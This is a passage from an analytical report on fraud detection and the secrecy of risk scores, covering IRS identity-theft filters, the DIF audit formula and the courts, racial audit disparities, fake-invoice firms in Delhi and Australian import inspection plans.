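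The selective labels problem is milder here than in customs. A victim who files a return finds that somebody has already used their taxpayer number, so the fraud is discovered even if the filters missed it. The exceptions are people who have no reason to file, most clearly the dead. The IRS had locked the accounts of 42.9 million dead people by the end of 2019.

### Fewer returns, larger claims

The more recent figures are counts of returns the IRS has confirmed as identity theft. They come from the 2018 TIGTA report and two later ones, *Constantly Evolving Refund Fraud Patterns Require Continued Refinement and Development of Detection* (2020) and *The IRS Continues to Improve the Detection and Prevention of Individual Identity* (2026).

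| Year | Confirmed returns | Refunds stopped | Average claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 652,000 | $7.2 billion | $11,000 |
| 2018 | 649,000 | $3.1 billion | $4,800 |
| 2019 | 443,000 | $1.9 billion | $4,200 |
| 2024 | 185,000 | $4.2 billion | $22,700 |
| 2025 (to November) | 144,000 | $2.8 billion | $19,400 |

This series is narrower than the first one. It has $3.1 billion stopped in 2018, compared with $6.1 billion in the IRS estimate, so its $4.2 billion for 2024 is not a continuation of the earlier table. It also leaves out refunds paid to thieves, and a fall in confirmed fraudulent returns could mean either less fraud or better-hidden fraud.

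The average claim was about five times as large in 2024 as in 2019. Thieves may have switched to fewer, larger claims. The IRS also adjusts the minimum dollar amounts in its filters, and a higher minimum would remove small claims from the count even if thieves did nothing differently.

Counts from early in the season are even harder to interpret. The IRS had confirmed 2,499 identity-theft returns by early March 2021, 9,626 a year later and 12,617 by March 2023, according to CPA Practice Advisor (2023). TIGTA's *Interim Results of the 2026 Filing Season* (2026) gives about 6,000 for late February 2025 and 19,000 for the same point in 2026. The number of returns held also rose between those two dates, from 678,000 to 1.3 million. IRS managers said that selection had been unusually low in 2025 and was back to normal, so much of the apparent increase may come from the IRS checking more returns.

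### Honest taxpayers in the filters

Most of the returns that the filters hold are genuine. TIGTA reports that the genuine share averaged 59% from 2018 to 2022, then fell to 55% in 2023 and 52% in 2024. In 2024 that meant 2.4 million genuine returns, or about 1.5% of all returns filed. The 52% figure matters to the staff who work through the held returns, and the 1.5% figure to a taxpayer wondering about the chance of a delay.

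The other 48% were not necessarily fraudulent. The IRS selected 4.4 million returns in 2024 and had confirmed only 185,000, about 4%, as identity theft by late December. Many of the rest were still unresolved, often presumably because nobody had answered the letter. In GAO's description of the system, an unanswered letter confirms fraud, but a 2019 pilot shows that this inference is unreliable. The IRS sent a second letter to 12,750 people whose returns looked likely to be genuine after a check against other government records, and 5,960 of them then proved their identity. Without the second letter, they would have lost their refunds, and a model trained on unanswered letters as examples of fraud would have counted their returns as identity theft.

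The IRS noticed more fraud among a group of returns that some filters had excluded, so it included the group for 2024 (TIGTA redacted which group it was). Selections from the group rose from 78,000 to 263,000, and the share of those that were legitimate rose from 22% to 50%. The number of legitimate returns held therefore rose by about 114,000, while the number of other returns held, which include unresolved cases, rose by about 71,000.

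After honest taxpayers proved their identity, the IRS took another 13 days on average to post their returns. If a thief's claim gets through, the victim waits about 18 months for the IRS to sort out the account. It may be reasonable to delay several honest people to spare one victim that wait, but the filters also stop many claims that would have harmed only the Treasury.

### Have thieves adapted to the filters?

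Government reports often say that fraud patterns are constantly evolving, but they mostly document gaps that thieves could have used, rather than showing that thieves switched to using them.

In 2015 the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration reported that the IRS's filters had missed 175,191 suspicious returns that listed self-employment income and claimed $611 million in refunds. The IRS widened the filters, and in 2017 they stopped $289 million in such refunds. The IRS also stopped exempting returns with foreign addresses from its clustering tools. Neither case shows that thieves had noticed the gap. They may have been filing such returns all along, without knowing that other kinds were more likely to be caught.

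The group that the IRS added in 2024 is a more likely example of displacement, because fraud was rising where some filters didn't apply. This resembles the Philippine importers' move into the exempt export zones. But Yang could track shipments before and after a dated rule change and use a comparison group. In the IRS case, redactions prevent outsiders from checking whether fraud in this group rose faster than elsewhere.

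Some filters also exclude small refunds. TIGTA found 27,566 returns, claiming about $47 each, that shared a characteristic with confirmed identity theft but fell below a filter's dollar limit. TIGTA wanted the limit removed or at least lowered, but the IRS replied that pursuing such sums would waste its resources. The IRS was probably right about these amounts, provided it watches for a rise in the number of small claims.

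Thieves may also have moved to other kinds of return. The IRS reported a sharp increase in fraudulent business and partnership returns in 2018, when attempts on individual refunds fell by $5.9 billion from 2017. But according to GAO, by August 2019 the IRS had cleared 77% of the suspicious business returns it reviewed and confirmed about 4% as identity theft. The confirmed returns claimed $384 million. Unless most of the fraud was in the remaining fifth, business returns could have absorbed only a small part of the decline.

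In a later business fraud, the IRS sent more than $93 million in fraudulent refund checks to 20 businesses after staff failed to verify callers properly and gave them account information, CFO Dive reports. The fraudsters didn't need to beat a score. TIGTA blamed managers who knew of the risk and did nothing. Nothing suggests that the filters on individual returns led these fraudsters to use the telephone.

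### Why speed matters

Suppose thieves find a type of claim that the filters miss. The loss before the authority responds is

claims per day × average claim × days until the response takes effect

and the delay includes the time to notice the fraud, to retrain a model or write a rule, and to put it into use. With 200 claims a day of $3,000 each and a delay of 30 days, the loss is $18 million.

GAO's 2018 report gives some idea of how long the later steps take. Changing a threshold took the IRS about 24 hours. Changing a rule or model needed a governance board's approval and took 10 business days on average. The full update ran on a yearly cycle, with evaluation from February and testing from September to December. Holding refunds helps as well, because the IRS can still stop any claim it hasn't yet paid. If it takes 16 days to notice the fraud, the options compare as follows:

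| Response | Days of claims lost | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| New rule after 14 more days | 30 | $18.0 million |
| Lower threshold after 1 more day | 17 | $10.2 million |
| New rule, with every refund held for 14 days | 16 | $9.6 million |
| Lower threshold, with the same hold | 3 | $1.8 million |

Lowering the threshold also flags more honest returns, and it works only if the new claims already score fairly high. Holding every refund for two weeks would inconvenience more than a hundred million people. The hold that began in 2017 is a sensible compromise because it covers only refunds with certain credits.

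The formula is based on a steady flow of claims. If thieves file more once they see that a method works, shortening the delay prevents a larger share of the loss. For example, if claims start at 200 a day and double every 10 days, a 30-day delay costs about $59 million and a 15-day delay about $15 million, so halving the delay prevents almost three quarters of the loss.

Part of the delay lies outside the IRS's control. Employers must send in wage forms by 31 January, but the deadline for forms on pensions and gambling winnings is 31 March. By mid-April 2024, the IRS had received some 15 million returns with pension income before the matching form was available, and these returns claimed over $46 billion in refunds. An earlier deadline would require a change in the law but no improvement to any model, and the IRS estimates that it could protect $944 million over ten years.

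Alerts from state tax agencies and tax software companies also speed up detection. The IRS received 312 of these alerts in fiscal 2025 (up to August) and acted on 94, in some cases by changing a filter.

### What payment companies know about delay and adaptation

Card companies and online shops face the same problem with more data and faster feedback, so they can measure some of this better. *Credit Card Fraud Detection and Concept-Drift Adaptation with Delayed Supervised Information*, by Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, describes two ways that payments get labelled as fraudulent or genuine. Investigators phone the holders of the cards with the riskiest payments and find out almost at once whether those payments were fraudulent. Every other payment counts as genuine unless the customer complains within a certain number of days.

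The usual approach is to train one model on all the labels, which gives the few fresh ones little influence. These fresh labels come from investigators, who check only payments that an earlier model had flagged. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues trained one model on the investigators' answers and another on the delayed labels, then averaged the two scores. On two sets of real card transactions, this substantially raised the share of alerts that turned out to be fraud. To test whether the gain came from reacting faster to change, they altered the data to create artificial shifts in the fraud pattern on chosen days.

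*Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (Tax, de Vries and colleagues, 2021) draws on experience at the travel site Booking.com. Investigations there take minutes to days, and notices of fraud from outside take days to weeks. When a payment is blocked, nobody finds out whether it would have been fraudulent, so it has no label. According to the paper, fraudsters increase the attacks that work, cut back those that fail, and occasionally retry an old method to see whether the system still catches it. These are practitioners' observations without figures, and the paper describes insight into how fraudsters respond as limited.

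A model that learns only from recent data adapts quickly to new attacks, but it may no longer detect one that fraudsters abandoned a year ago because it had stopped working. If fraudsters do retry old methods, keeping the old rules running alongside the model is an easy precaution.

Amazon uses a system that adjusts continuously. Butler, Fan and Faloutsos (2026), in *FraudFox*, describe how it blends the scores of several separate fraud detectors. Each time the truth about an order becomes known, the system shifts weight towards the detectors that were right. It can also give an order more influence the closer it came to the line between passing and investigation:

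influence = β × e^(−α × D)

where D is the distance from the line, and α and β are settings that Amazon chooses by trial. If α is 1, an order at distance 2 counts about 14% as much as one exactly on the line. The reasoning is that fraudsters probe the system and settle just below the line, as the Philippine importers did below the inspection limit.

Butler and colleagues illustrate this clustering with a sketch but don't measure it. Their evidence from the live system is a graph in which losses are visibly lower with the blending than without it, but they publish no figures. They test how the system responds to a sudden change using synthetic data in which a good detector and a useless one swap places. The system recovers, and does so faster when it discounts older data. The test is good evidence that the method can adapt to such a change, but it doesn't show how often real fraudsters cause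 one.

### Fake-invoice firms in Delhi

An identity thief can drop one stolen name and switch to another, and a fraudster can do the same with firms. Under a value-added tax (VAT), a business charges tax on its sales and subtracts the tax it has paid on its purchases, using its suppliers' invoices as proof. Some firms in Delhi existed only to sell false invoices to real businesses, which used them to claim tax credits for purchases they had never made.

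Suppose the tax rate is 10% and a shop has sales of 1,000,000 rupees and purchases of 400,000. It owes 60,000. If it buys a false invoice for purchases of 500,000, it owes only 10,000, so it gains if the invoice costs less than 50,000. The firm that issued the invoice owes the state that 50,000, but it has no real business to protect and can disappear.

The economists Aprajit Mahajan and Shekhar Mittal and their co-authors trained a machine-learning model to find fake-invoice firms from their VAT returns, which also showed whom the firms traded with. They later evaluated the model in the field. They too faced the selective labels problem, since a firm the tax department had never caught could be honest or merely undiscovered.

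This makes accuracy on past data hard to interpret. If a model's 1,000 most suspicious firms include 200 that officials had already caught, the share of false firms among them could be anywhere from 20% to 100%. The model may also have learned to recognise the kinds of firms officials tend to catch. Visiting the other 800 would show how many are false, but only if inspectors arrive while there is still evidence to find.

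A model that scores firms on their tax returns may catch a short-lived firm too late. For example, a firm might register in January and start selling fake invoices immediately. Its first quarterly return arrives at the end of April, the model scores it in May, and an inspector visits in June to find an empty office. If the invoices cost the state 1 million rupees a month, it has lost 5 million by then, and the owner needs only a new registration to start again. A model that required a year of returns would never have scored the firm. Retraining the model more often doesn't help, because the delay comes from waiting for the firm's own data.

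A new firm can defeat a risk score based on history because it has no history to score. A refund thief defeats it by filing under the stolen identity of an honest taxpayer, whose history can make the false return look safer than it is.

Checks at registration would shorten the wait in Delhi but would place some burden on honest new businesses. Tax officials could also use records of who has bought false invoices. These records stay useful after the firms that issued the invoices have gone, because a shop with premises, stock and regular customers can't vanish as easily as its supplier. A new firm that sells mainly to these buyers would be suspect from its first return.

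## The secret American audit score and the courts on secrecy

The IRS has scored individual tax returns for audit since 1969 with a formula, the Discriminant Index Function (DIF), that it has never published. Most taxpayers, unlike refund thieves, have too little experience of the system to work the formula out. The DIF is therefore a long test of secrecy as a defence against evaders, and American judges have had to examine that secrecy.

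### How random audits produce a score

The formula is built from audits of returns chosen at random rather than on suspicion. The National Research Program (NRP) has traditionally grouped individual returns by income, self-employment and use of refundable credits, then drawn a random sample from each group. Statisticians use a method called discriminant analysis on the audit results to find the combination of entries that best separates returns needing a large correction from the rest.

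In the simplest case, where the entries vary independently of each other, the weight on an entry is

(average among returns with large corrections − average among other returns) / variance

Here are two invented entries:

| Entry | Average, large corrections | Average, other returns | Standard deviation | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deductions as a share of income | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 20 |
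| Business expenses as a share of receipts | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 2.5 |

A return with shares of 0.35 and 0.70 scores 20 × 0.35 + 2.5 × 0.70 = 8.75. One with shares of 0.20 and 0.95 scores 6.4, despite its higher expense share. Expenses have a small weight because they vary so much between businesses that a high figure means little. Anyone who had the audit results could calculate the weights, so the IRS guards the data as closely as the formula.

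The IRS still selects returns with a scoring technique from the 1960s and delivers them for review with the highest scores first. Employees used to read each return and decide what to audit, a step called classification, but different employees reached different conclusions about the same returns. TIGTA reports that, after a controlled pilot, the IRS gave this step to the machine-learning model, which suggests three issues to ask about for each return.

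Only about 29% of the field audits that the small-business division closed in fiscal 2023 began with a DIF score, though the share varies widely from year to year. For some mid-sized corporations, a model that detects anomalies has replaced an older formula that chose returns for new examiners to train on. Nearly half of the audits under that formula had ended with no change. Another model selected 82 large partnerships, with average assets of more than $10 billion, for tax year 2021. The model most likely to replace DIF for individual returns was still a pilot in 2025. An official has since told GAO that the IRS may not deploy one of its audit-ranking models, possibly this one, because the agency may no longer have the staff to do the audits.

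Outsiders can't easily tell how well DIF works. TIGTA found that in most classes of return, audits of the highest scorers did not bring in more tax than audits of lower scorers. The IRS rejected this, saying its research audits supported the score. Both could be right, because an auditor who opens a low-scoring return usually has some other reason to, such as a tip or a related case, so the low scorers who are audited are not typical. In 2020 TIGTA also looked at 1,142 returns with combined losses of at least $100,000. Audits of these produced $53,183 each on average, more than audits under seven of the division's ten field-audit strategies. The IRS had also found in its own projects that such returns were more productive to audit than those DIF selected.

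### Inputs, weights, cut-off and outcomes

An authority that calls its score secret may be hiding any of four things, some of which would help an evader much more than others.

| What is secret | Use to an evader | Use to everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs: the entries that count | Shows which lines to consider changing | Shows whether an entry stands in for race or disability |
| Weights: how much each entry counts | Shows which change lowers the score most cheaply | Allows an independent test for errors |
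| Cut-off: the score that triggers a review | Shows when to stop | Shows how close an honest return came to an audit |
| Outcomes: who faces an audit, and what it finds | Shows which groups rarely face one | Shows whether the audits are fair and productive |

Suppose the cut-off in the invented example is 8 and the taxpayer with a score of 8.75 has an income of $100,000. If they know the weights and the cut-off, they can lower their score to 8 by claiming $3,750 less than their current $35,000 in deductions. If they know only the weights, they can tell what to cut but not by how much. If they know only the list of inputs, they might cut their expenses instead, and reducing the expense share by the same amount lowers the score by only 0.09.

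The IRS keeps the score's weights and cut-off secret. It can't hide all the inputs, since taxpayers fill in the return themselves. It also publishes audit rates and the share of audits that end with no change for broad groups. These figures would help an evader only if the groups were narrow enough to aim for.

### Long v. IRS and the 1981 amendment

In the 1970s Susan and Philip Long asked the IRS for computer tapes from the Taxpayer Compliance Measurement Program, the forerunner of the NRP. In 1979 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that the Freedom of Information Act covered the tapes, as long as releasing them carried no significant risk of identifying a taxpayer. In a companion case, the same court upheld an order to release tapes that the IRS had already stripped of names and passed to another agency, but the Supreme Court put the order on hold.

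Congress then amended section 6103(b)(2) of the tax code in 1981. The amendment says that no law requires the IRS to disclose its standards for selecting returns, or the data behind them, if the Treasury Secretary determines that disclosure would "seriously impair" tax enforcement. TRAC, a research centre that Susan Long later co-founded, reproduces the text. A House committee named the Longs' cases as the reason for the change and said that confidentiality outweighed any legitimate public interest in the data.

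In *Long v. IRS* (1984), the Ninth Circuit rejected the government's argument that judges had nothing left to decide once the tax commissioner had declared that disclosure would do harm. The court accepted that the amendment applied to the Longs, even though they had sued before it existed, but required the trial judge to decide independently whether releasing these tapes would cause the harm. The IRS had to prove this with detailed statements, and the commissioner's statement had not explained how the tapes would endanger the formula. The judge had to give the commissioner's opinion some deference, and could read documents in private and hear the IRS without the Longs present.

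The courts eventually let the IRS withhold the tapes it had used to develop the formula. That outcome is defensible because a competent statistician could have come close to rebuilding the score from the tapes. The procedure's weakness is that the Longs could not answer evidence they never saw, and few judges can tell for themselves whether a dataset would reveal a formula's weights.

The amendment also protects more data as models change, because it covers data that the IRS uses, or will use, to set selection standards. Audit results are the best evidence of whether a score is fair, but they become protected once the IRS uses them to train it. TIGTA wants the IRS to train its newer models on ordinary audit results. This makes statistical sense, but it would give the IRS an argument for withholding those results too. Shaikh reports that the IRS has already denied information requests about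 its AI.

### What taxpayers and preparers have inferred

Tax advisers describe the secret score with some confidence, but the two accounts cited here offer no evidence. Asian Journal's *How IRS scores your income tax returns for audit Part 3*, a newspaper column, says the score depends on two figures, total positive income and total gross receipts. More probably, these figures determine a return's class, and the score then compares the return with others in that class. Get IRS Help's *DIF Score Audit Selection*, from a firm that sells help with tax problems, says the score is raised by high deductions relative to income, profit margins that are low for the industry, and round numbers. The first two are plausible, given how the method works.

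American tax preparers, like Italian accountants, see too few audits to learn much about how the secret score works. Even a national firm with a million clients would have to separate the audits triggered by the score, known as DIF, from other audits, and the IRS doesn't tell taxpayers their scores.

But an evader doesn't need the weights to know that it helps to look like other people with a similar income and occupation. The IRS publishes average deductions by income, so anyone can see what is ordinary. Secrecy stops evaders from working out exactly how much they can get away with, but it does much less to stop someone who is content to invent an average deduction. The newer models, which look for unusual combinations of entries, have the same weakness.

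### What secrecy hid about race

*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (2023) estimated that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at between 2.9 and 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, a group from universities and the Treasury, did the research with the IRS's cooperation.

Tax returns don't record race, so the researchers estimated the probability that each person was Black from their name and neighbourhood. They calculated the disparity in two ways. Suppose two groups of taxpayers are the same size. In one, each person has a 20% chance of being Black and the audit rate is 0.44%. In the other, each person has an 80% chance of being Black and the audit rate is 0.86%.

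- Weighting each person by the probability gives audit rates of 0.78% for Black taxpayers and 0.52% for others, a gap of about 0.25 points. This is usually too small, because both averages mix people of different races.
- Drawing a line through the two groups and extending it to probabilities of 0% and 100% gives rates of 0.30% and 1.00%, a gap of 0.70 points. This is usually too large, because it attributes everything that differs between the groups to race.

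The true gap lies between the two figures if Black taxpayers face more audits than others within each group, and if people of the same race face more audits in the second group than in the first. Elzayn and colleagues checked such assumptions against North Carolina voter records, which include self-reported race.

Much of the disparity came from audits of people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, which supplements the pay of low-income workers. A separate automated system, not DIF, selects most of these returns. GAO's *Tax Enforcement* (2024) found that the IRS reviewed that system regularly but didn't check it for unintended bias. The study is therefore strong evidence about one kind of audit but offers little evidence about whether DIF is biased.

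Elzayn and colleagues used the NRP's random audits to simulate other ways of selecting returns. Choosing the returns with the most unreported tax would not have increased audits of Black taxpayers. Three policies raised their audit rate: minimising audits that find nothing, looking for wrongly claimed credits instead of all unreported tax, and limiting audits of more complicated returns.

The first choice affects which returns are audited. For example, one return might have an 80% chance of containing a $1,500 error and another a 30% chance of containing a $20,000 error. An office that wants few fruitless audits would pick the first return, worth $1,200 on average, while one that wants revenue would pick the second, worth $6,000. This is a policy decision, and an evader gains almost nothing from knowing which goal the office has chosen. Evaders could, however, exploit the limit on complicated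 returns. If claimants knew that the IRS rarely audited people who also reported business income, some would invent a business.

Secrecy delayed the discovery of the disparity, because the people running the system hadn't looked for it and outsiders could not calculate it without individual returns. According to Bloomberg Tax's *Week in Insights*, the disparity probably arose from attempts to keep audits cheap and not from overt racism. An outside check is good at finding that kind of cause. After the study, the IRS acknowledged the problem, audited fewer claimants of the credit and began testing two new selection models, according to a TIGTA summary, *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024*. The IRS had no test results to report at that point.

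Vetted researchers found the disparity while the formula's weights stayed secret, so the study is a better argument for giving such researchers access than for full disclosure. The drawback is that the IRS decides who gets access.

### Fewer random audits

Both DIF and the simulations by Elzayn and colleagues depend on random audits, and the IRS now does far fewer of them. GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024) gives the approximate number for each tax year.

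| Tax year | Research audits | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 45,000 | First NRP sample |
| 2006 | 12,800 | Estimates now pool three years |
| 2007–2014 | 12,500–14,200 | None |
| 2015 | 14,200 | More data on a health-insurance credit |
| 2016 | 3,400 | Temporary cut to reduce costs |
| 2017–2018 | 4,000 | Cut made lasting |
| 2019 | 8,000 | Half by the old method, half by AI models |
| 2020 | 1,500 | AI models only |
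| 2021 | 4,000 | AI models only |

The IRS receives roughly 160 million individual returns a year, so 4,000 audits give each taxpayer about a one in 40,000 chance of selection. That chance is too small to deter evasion, and the IRS runs the programme to learn about taxpayers. If a new trick appears on one return in 1,000, a simple random sample of 45,000 returns would include about 45 examples, while a sample of 1,500 would include one or two.

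The programme's main drawback is that it takes up examiners' time, which the IRS could spend on suspicious returns. If auditing a suspicious return brings in $10,000 more than auditing a random one, the IRS gives up $40 million a year by doing 4,000 random audits. That is small compared with the annual tax gap, the difference between what taxpayers owe and what they pay voluntarily and on time, which the IRS projected at $688 billion for 2021. But it matters more to an agency that is losing auditors. The programme also burdens the many honest people in the sample, who have to justify their returns although nobody suspects them.

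The IRS uses AI models to divide its research audits into two samples. For the first, of about 1,500 returns, the models group returns by how much an audit might reveal about new or recently unseen kinds of error. The IRS then draws at random within each group, and every return has some chance of selection. This is exploration, which means inspecting cases to give the model new information. The second sample, of 2,500, consists of returns likely to yield a large amount of tax.

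The redesign should find more errors per audit, but it samples fewer people from some groups. The old samples included more than 2,500 claimants of the Earned Income Tax Credit each year, and the new ones include fewer than 500. This reduction will make it harder to repeat the study of racial disparities just as the IRS changes how it audits these claimants.

Random selection doesn't guarantee a correct label either, because examiners miss things. The IRS compares how much different examiners find and scales up the results to allow for what the less successful ones overlooked. For 2014 to 2016, this raised its estimate of tax lost through individual underreporting from $145 billion a year to $278 billion. The adjustment can't account for errors that every examiner misses. In one pilot, specialists in very wealthy taxpayers reviewed the same returns as the programme's usual examiners and generally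 identified different issues. A score trained on the usual examiners' findings would miss the issues those examiners overlook.

### Estimating and collecting with the same audits

Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2023), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, proposed a way to use one set of audits both to raise revenue and to measure evasion across the population. They worked with the IRS and tested the method on past NRP audits.

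Their method sorts returns into bins by predicted risk. It audits more heavily in the high-risk bins but leaves every return a known chance of selection above zero. When estimating the total, each audited return then counts as 1 divided by its chance of selection. For example, take 1,000 returns, of which 100 risky ones hide $5,000 each on average and the other 900 hide $300. The true total is $770,000, and there is time for 50 audits. If the audited returns match the averages for their groups, the results are:

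| Plan | Audits of risky returns | Audits of the rest | Tax found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly random | 5 | 45 | $38,500 | $770,000 |
| Only risky returns | 50 | 0 | $250,000 | $500,000, with nothing known about the rest |
| Mixed | 40 | 10 | $203,000 | $770,000 |

The mixed plan collects more than five times as much as the random one and still gets the total right. But its estimate is volatile, because each of the ten audits in the low-risk group stands for 90 returns. If one of those audits found $10,000, the estimate would more than double. Henderson and colleagues found that their method raised about as much revenue as methods that did not try to produce an unbiased estimate, but a real office would have to decide how much volatility it could tolerate.

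The IRS is considering a different combination, supplementing its small research samples with results from ordinary audits. This is harder to do well because officials use judgement in choosing ordinary audits, so the chance of selection is usually unknown and there is no correct weight to give each result.

### Records that nobody wrote

Some of the details about its models that the IRS keeps from the public are not documented internally either. GAO found in 2024 that an analyst could not have run or updated the NRP's selection models from the existing documents, several of which were drafts. The IRS had already dropped the old sampling method without a plan for judging whether the new one was better. In 2026, GAO found that more than a quarter of the entries in the IRS's internal AI inventory did not explain how the agency would benefit, and that the inventory left out several tools for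 building criminal cases.

FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (2026) reports on TIGTA's check of five AI projects that September. The IRS said it had tested the data for all five, but only one had documents describing the tests. The IRS agreed to adopt standard procedures and to finish impact assessments for its deployed high-impact systems by November 2026. Secrecy from evaders is easier to defend when an inspector with full access can verify the agency's claims, but four of these projects had no testing records for TIGTA to check.

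Staff cuts make this harder to fix. The IRS team that oversees AI lost more than three quarters of its staff in 2025. The Fiscal Times' *IRS Audit Revenue Drops 35% Following Trump’s Staffing Cuts* (2026) reports that the IRS started about 30% fewer audits of individuals in fiscal 2025 than the year before, and that audit revenue fell from roughly $10 billion to $6.5 billion.

### Dutch and British rulings

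In 2020 the District Court of The Hague considered SyRI (System Risk Indication), which allowed Dutch agencies to combine records on subjects such as tax, benefits, work and housing, and used a risk model to pick out people for fraud investigations. The government would not disclose the model or its indicators, even to the judges, saying that people could adjust their behaviour accordingly.

The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but found that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights because the system was too opaque and had too few safeguards against misuse. The judges could not verify the government's description of the model, or rule out that it discriminated against people in the poorer neighbourhoods where agencies had used it. The government did not appeal, and SyRI ended. The judgment doesn't oblige an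 authority to publish every indicator. The Dutch government lost largely because it offered no substitute for publication, such as the private review by a judge that the Ninth Circuit had allowed in the Longs' case.

The British dispute was over information much less sensitive than a formula. In December 2023 Thomas Elsbury, a tax adviser, asked HMRC about the use of AI, including large language models, by the staff who check claims for research and development tax relief. HMRC first said that it held the information but would not release it because release could harm tax collection. It then refused to confirm or deny that it held any. The Information Commissioner, who enforces Britain's freedom of information law, supported HMRC.

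In *Elsbury v Information Commissioner* (2025), a tribunal overturned that decision. It ruled that the Commissioner had given too much weight to a risk for which there was no evidence and too little to the benefits of openness. It also found that HMRC's silence would add to suspicion that officers were using AI improperly. HMRC had until 18 September 2025 to say whether it held the information, but it could still claim an exemption for the contents, so the ruling did not require it to disclose any risk score. An evader learns almost nothing from being told whether officials use a language model. In the United States, GAO (2026) has published details of 57 of the IRS's uses of AI.

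### When uncertainty deters

HMRC and the Dutch government assumed that evaders do better when they know more. Economic theory supports this only under certain conditions. The standard advice is to commit to an audit policy and announce it, which was also an argument for publishing Italy's benchmarks. Lang and Wambach (2013), in *The Fog of Fraud*, asked why insurers nevertheless publish so little about how they detect false claims.

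Their answer depends on ambiguity aversion, a dislike of bets with unknown odds. The evader in the earlier example gains 10,000 if no inspection comes, loses 20,000 if one does, and stops evading when the inspection rate exceeds one third. The authority can inspect at most 25% of declarations, but the evader knows only that the rate is between 5% and 45%.

| Evader | Rate they act on | Expected gain |
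|---|---|---|
| Knows the rate is 25% | 25% | +2,500 |
| Unsure, gives three quarters of the weight to the worst case | 35% | −500 |
| Unsure, gives three quarters of the weight to the best case | 15% | +5,500 |

Announcing the true rate would encourage the cautious evader in the second row. Lang and Wambach add that the uncertainty lasts only if customers can't work out the rate themselves. If all insurers had the same auditing costs, customers could work out how often it pays an insurer to investigate, but they can't do this when costs differ and they don't know which kind of insurer they have.

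Vagueness about the inspection rate helps an authority whose true rate is too low to deter evasion, if most potential evaders are cautious and have few chances to learn the rate. Someone who files one tax return a year fits that description, unlike a refund thief who files hundreds. People who make a living from fraud are also probably more comfortable than most with unknown odds. If the true rate is already high enough to deter evasion, the authority should make sure people know it. An authority can also publish the rule and stay vague about the rate, as happened with Italy's benchmarks.

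### When hiding a score makes it less accurate

Lang and Wambach's argument is about how often an authority checks. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) examines the scoring rule and shows that hiding it can make it classify people less accurately.

Suppose a customs office wants to clear, without inspection, traders whose records merit at least 70 points. It knows that any trader can add up to 10 points by tidying their paperwork and that adding more isn't worthwhile, so it sets the pass mark at 80. The table compares the results when traders know the mark and when they all guess it is 75.

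| Trader | True score | Mark of 80 published | Mark of 80 hidden, traders guess 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 78 | Improves to 80, passes | Makes no change, faces inspection |
| Honest | 72 | Improves to 80, passes | Improves to 75, faces inspection |
| Dishonest | 66 | Cannot reach 80, faces inspection | Improves to 75, faces inspection |

The office makes no mistakes when the mark is public, but when the mark is hidden, it wastes inspections on two honest traders. Both would fall short even if they guessed that the mark was 79. Lowering the mark to 75 doesn't fix this, because the dishonest trader at 66 and the honest one at 72 now both present a score of 75. Ghalme and colleagues call the difference in error rates the price of opacity and give conditions under which it is above zero. In their experiments with loan data, a classifier built for borrowers who know the rule did worse when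 borrowers had to infer it from other people's results.

The result holds only if the office has designed the rule to allow for manipulation. If it had published a mark of 70, the dishonest trader would have raised his score from 66 to 70 and passed, and secrecy would have helped. The office must also know roughly how far people can raise their scores, and dishonest traders must not be able to raise theirs much further than honest ones. This last condition often fails in tax and customs. If a forged invoice adds 20 points and costs less than a real one, a trader with a true score of 60 can pass a published mark of 80.

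DIF is one of the rules that secrecy protects. Statisticians fitted it to returns from people who didn't know the weights, without allowing for how those people would respond if they learned them. Publishing it unchanged would probably make it less accurate. Anyone who wants an open American score would have to design a new one, with entries that are hard to fake and a cut-off set on the assumption that people will aim for it.

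## Australian plant-import inspection under a rule importers know

Australia inspects many imported plant products under a rule that importers know. The rule relies on a record that officers write, so importers can't easily fake it. The officers look for insects, weed seeds, soil and plant diseases, not unpaid duty, so an importer can fail an inspection without meaning to break any rule.

### Ten passes in a row

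The rule is a continuous sampling plan, a method that H. F. Dodge published in 1943 for checking goods on a production line. The basic version works as follows:

1. Officers inspect every consignment until *i* in a row have passed.
2. After that they inspect only a fraction *f*, chosen at random.
3. If a consignment fails, the importer goes back to full inspection and needs another *i* passes in a row.

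Let *q* be the chance that a consignment passes, and assume it stays the same throughout. An importer spends an average of (1 − qⁱ) / [(1 − q) × qⁱ] consignments under full inspection, then 1 / [f × (1 − q)] at the lower rate before the next failure. Combining the two gives the long-run share of consignments that officers inspect:

F = f / (f + (1 − f) × qⁱ)

With *i* = 10 and *f* = 0.25, an importer whose consignments fail inspection 10% of the time averages 18.7 consignments under full inspection, then 40 at the lower rate. Officers inspect all of the 18.7 and a quarter of the 40, which is 28.7 out of 58.7, or 49%.

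| Failure rate | Share inspected | Contaminated consignments let in, per 1,000 imported |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 27% | 7 |
| 5% | 36% | 32 |
| 10% | 49% | 51 |
| 20% | 76% | 49 |
| 30% | 92% | 23 |

The last column assumes that inspectors notice all contamination. Its values never rise above about 56, however careless the importer is, because more failures lead to more inspections. A flat inspection rate of 25% would let in 150 per 1,000 from an importer with a 20% failure rate.

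The random selection in step 2 also limits the selective labels problem, because officers go on checking a known share of trusted importers' consignments.

### When care stops paying

An importer who knows the rule may vary *q*. Someone who sends ten clean consignments and then only contaminated ones will get three contaminated consignments in, on average, before officers catch the fourth. That is 3 in every 14 consignments, or 214 per 1,000, almost four times the maximum for an importer with a constant failure rate.

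Whether an importer saves money by relaxing depends on what a failure costs. *Testing incentive-based drivers for importer compliance*, by Rossiter, Mody and colleagues, gives typical costs for a consignment of vegetable seeds. The government charged 50 Australian dollars per quarter-hour, transport to an inspection site cost about $150, and the inspection made about $50 worth of seed unsaleable. A short inspection therefore cost at least $250, not counting staff time and a delay of a few days.

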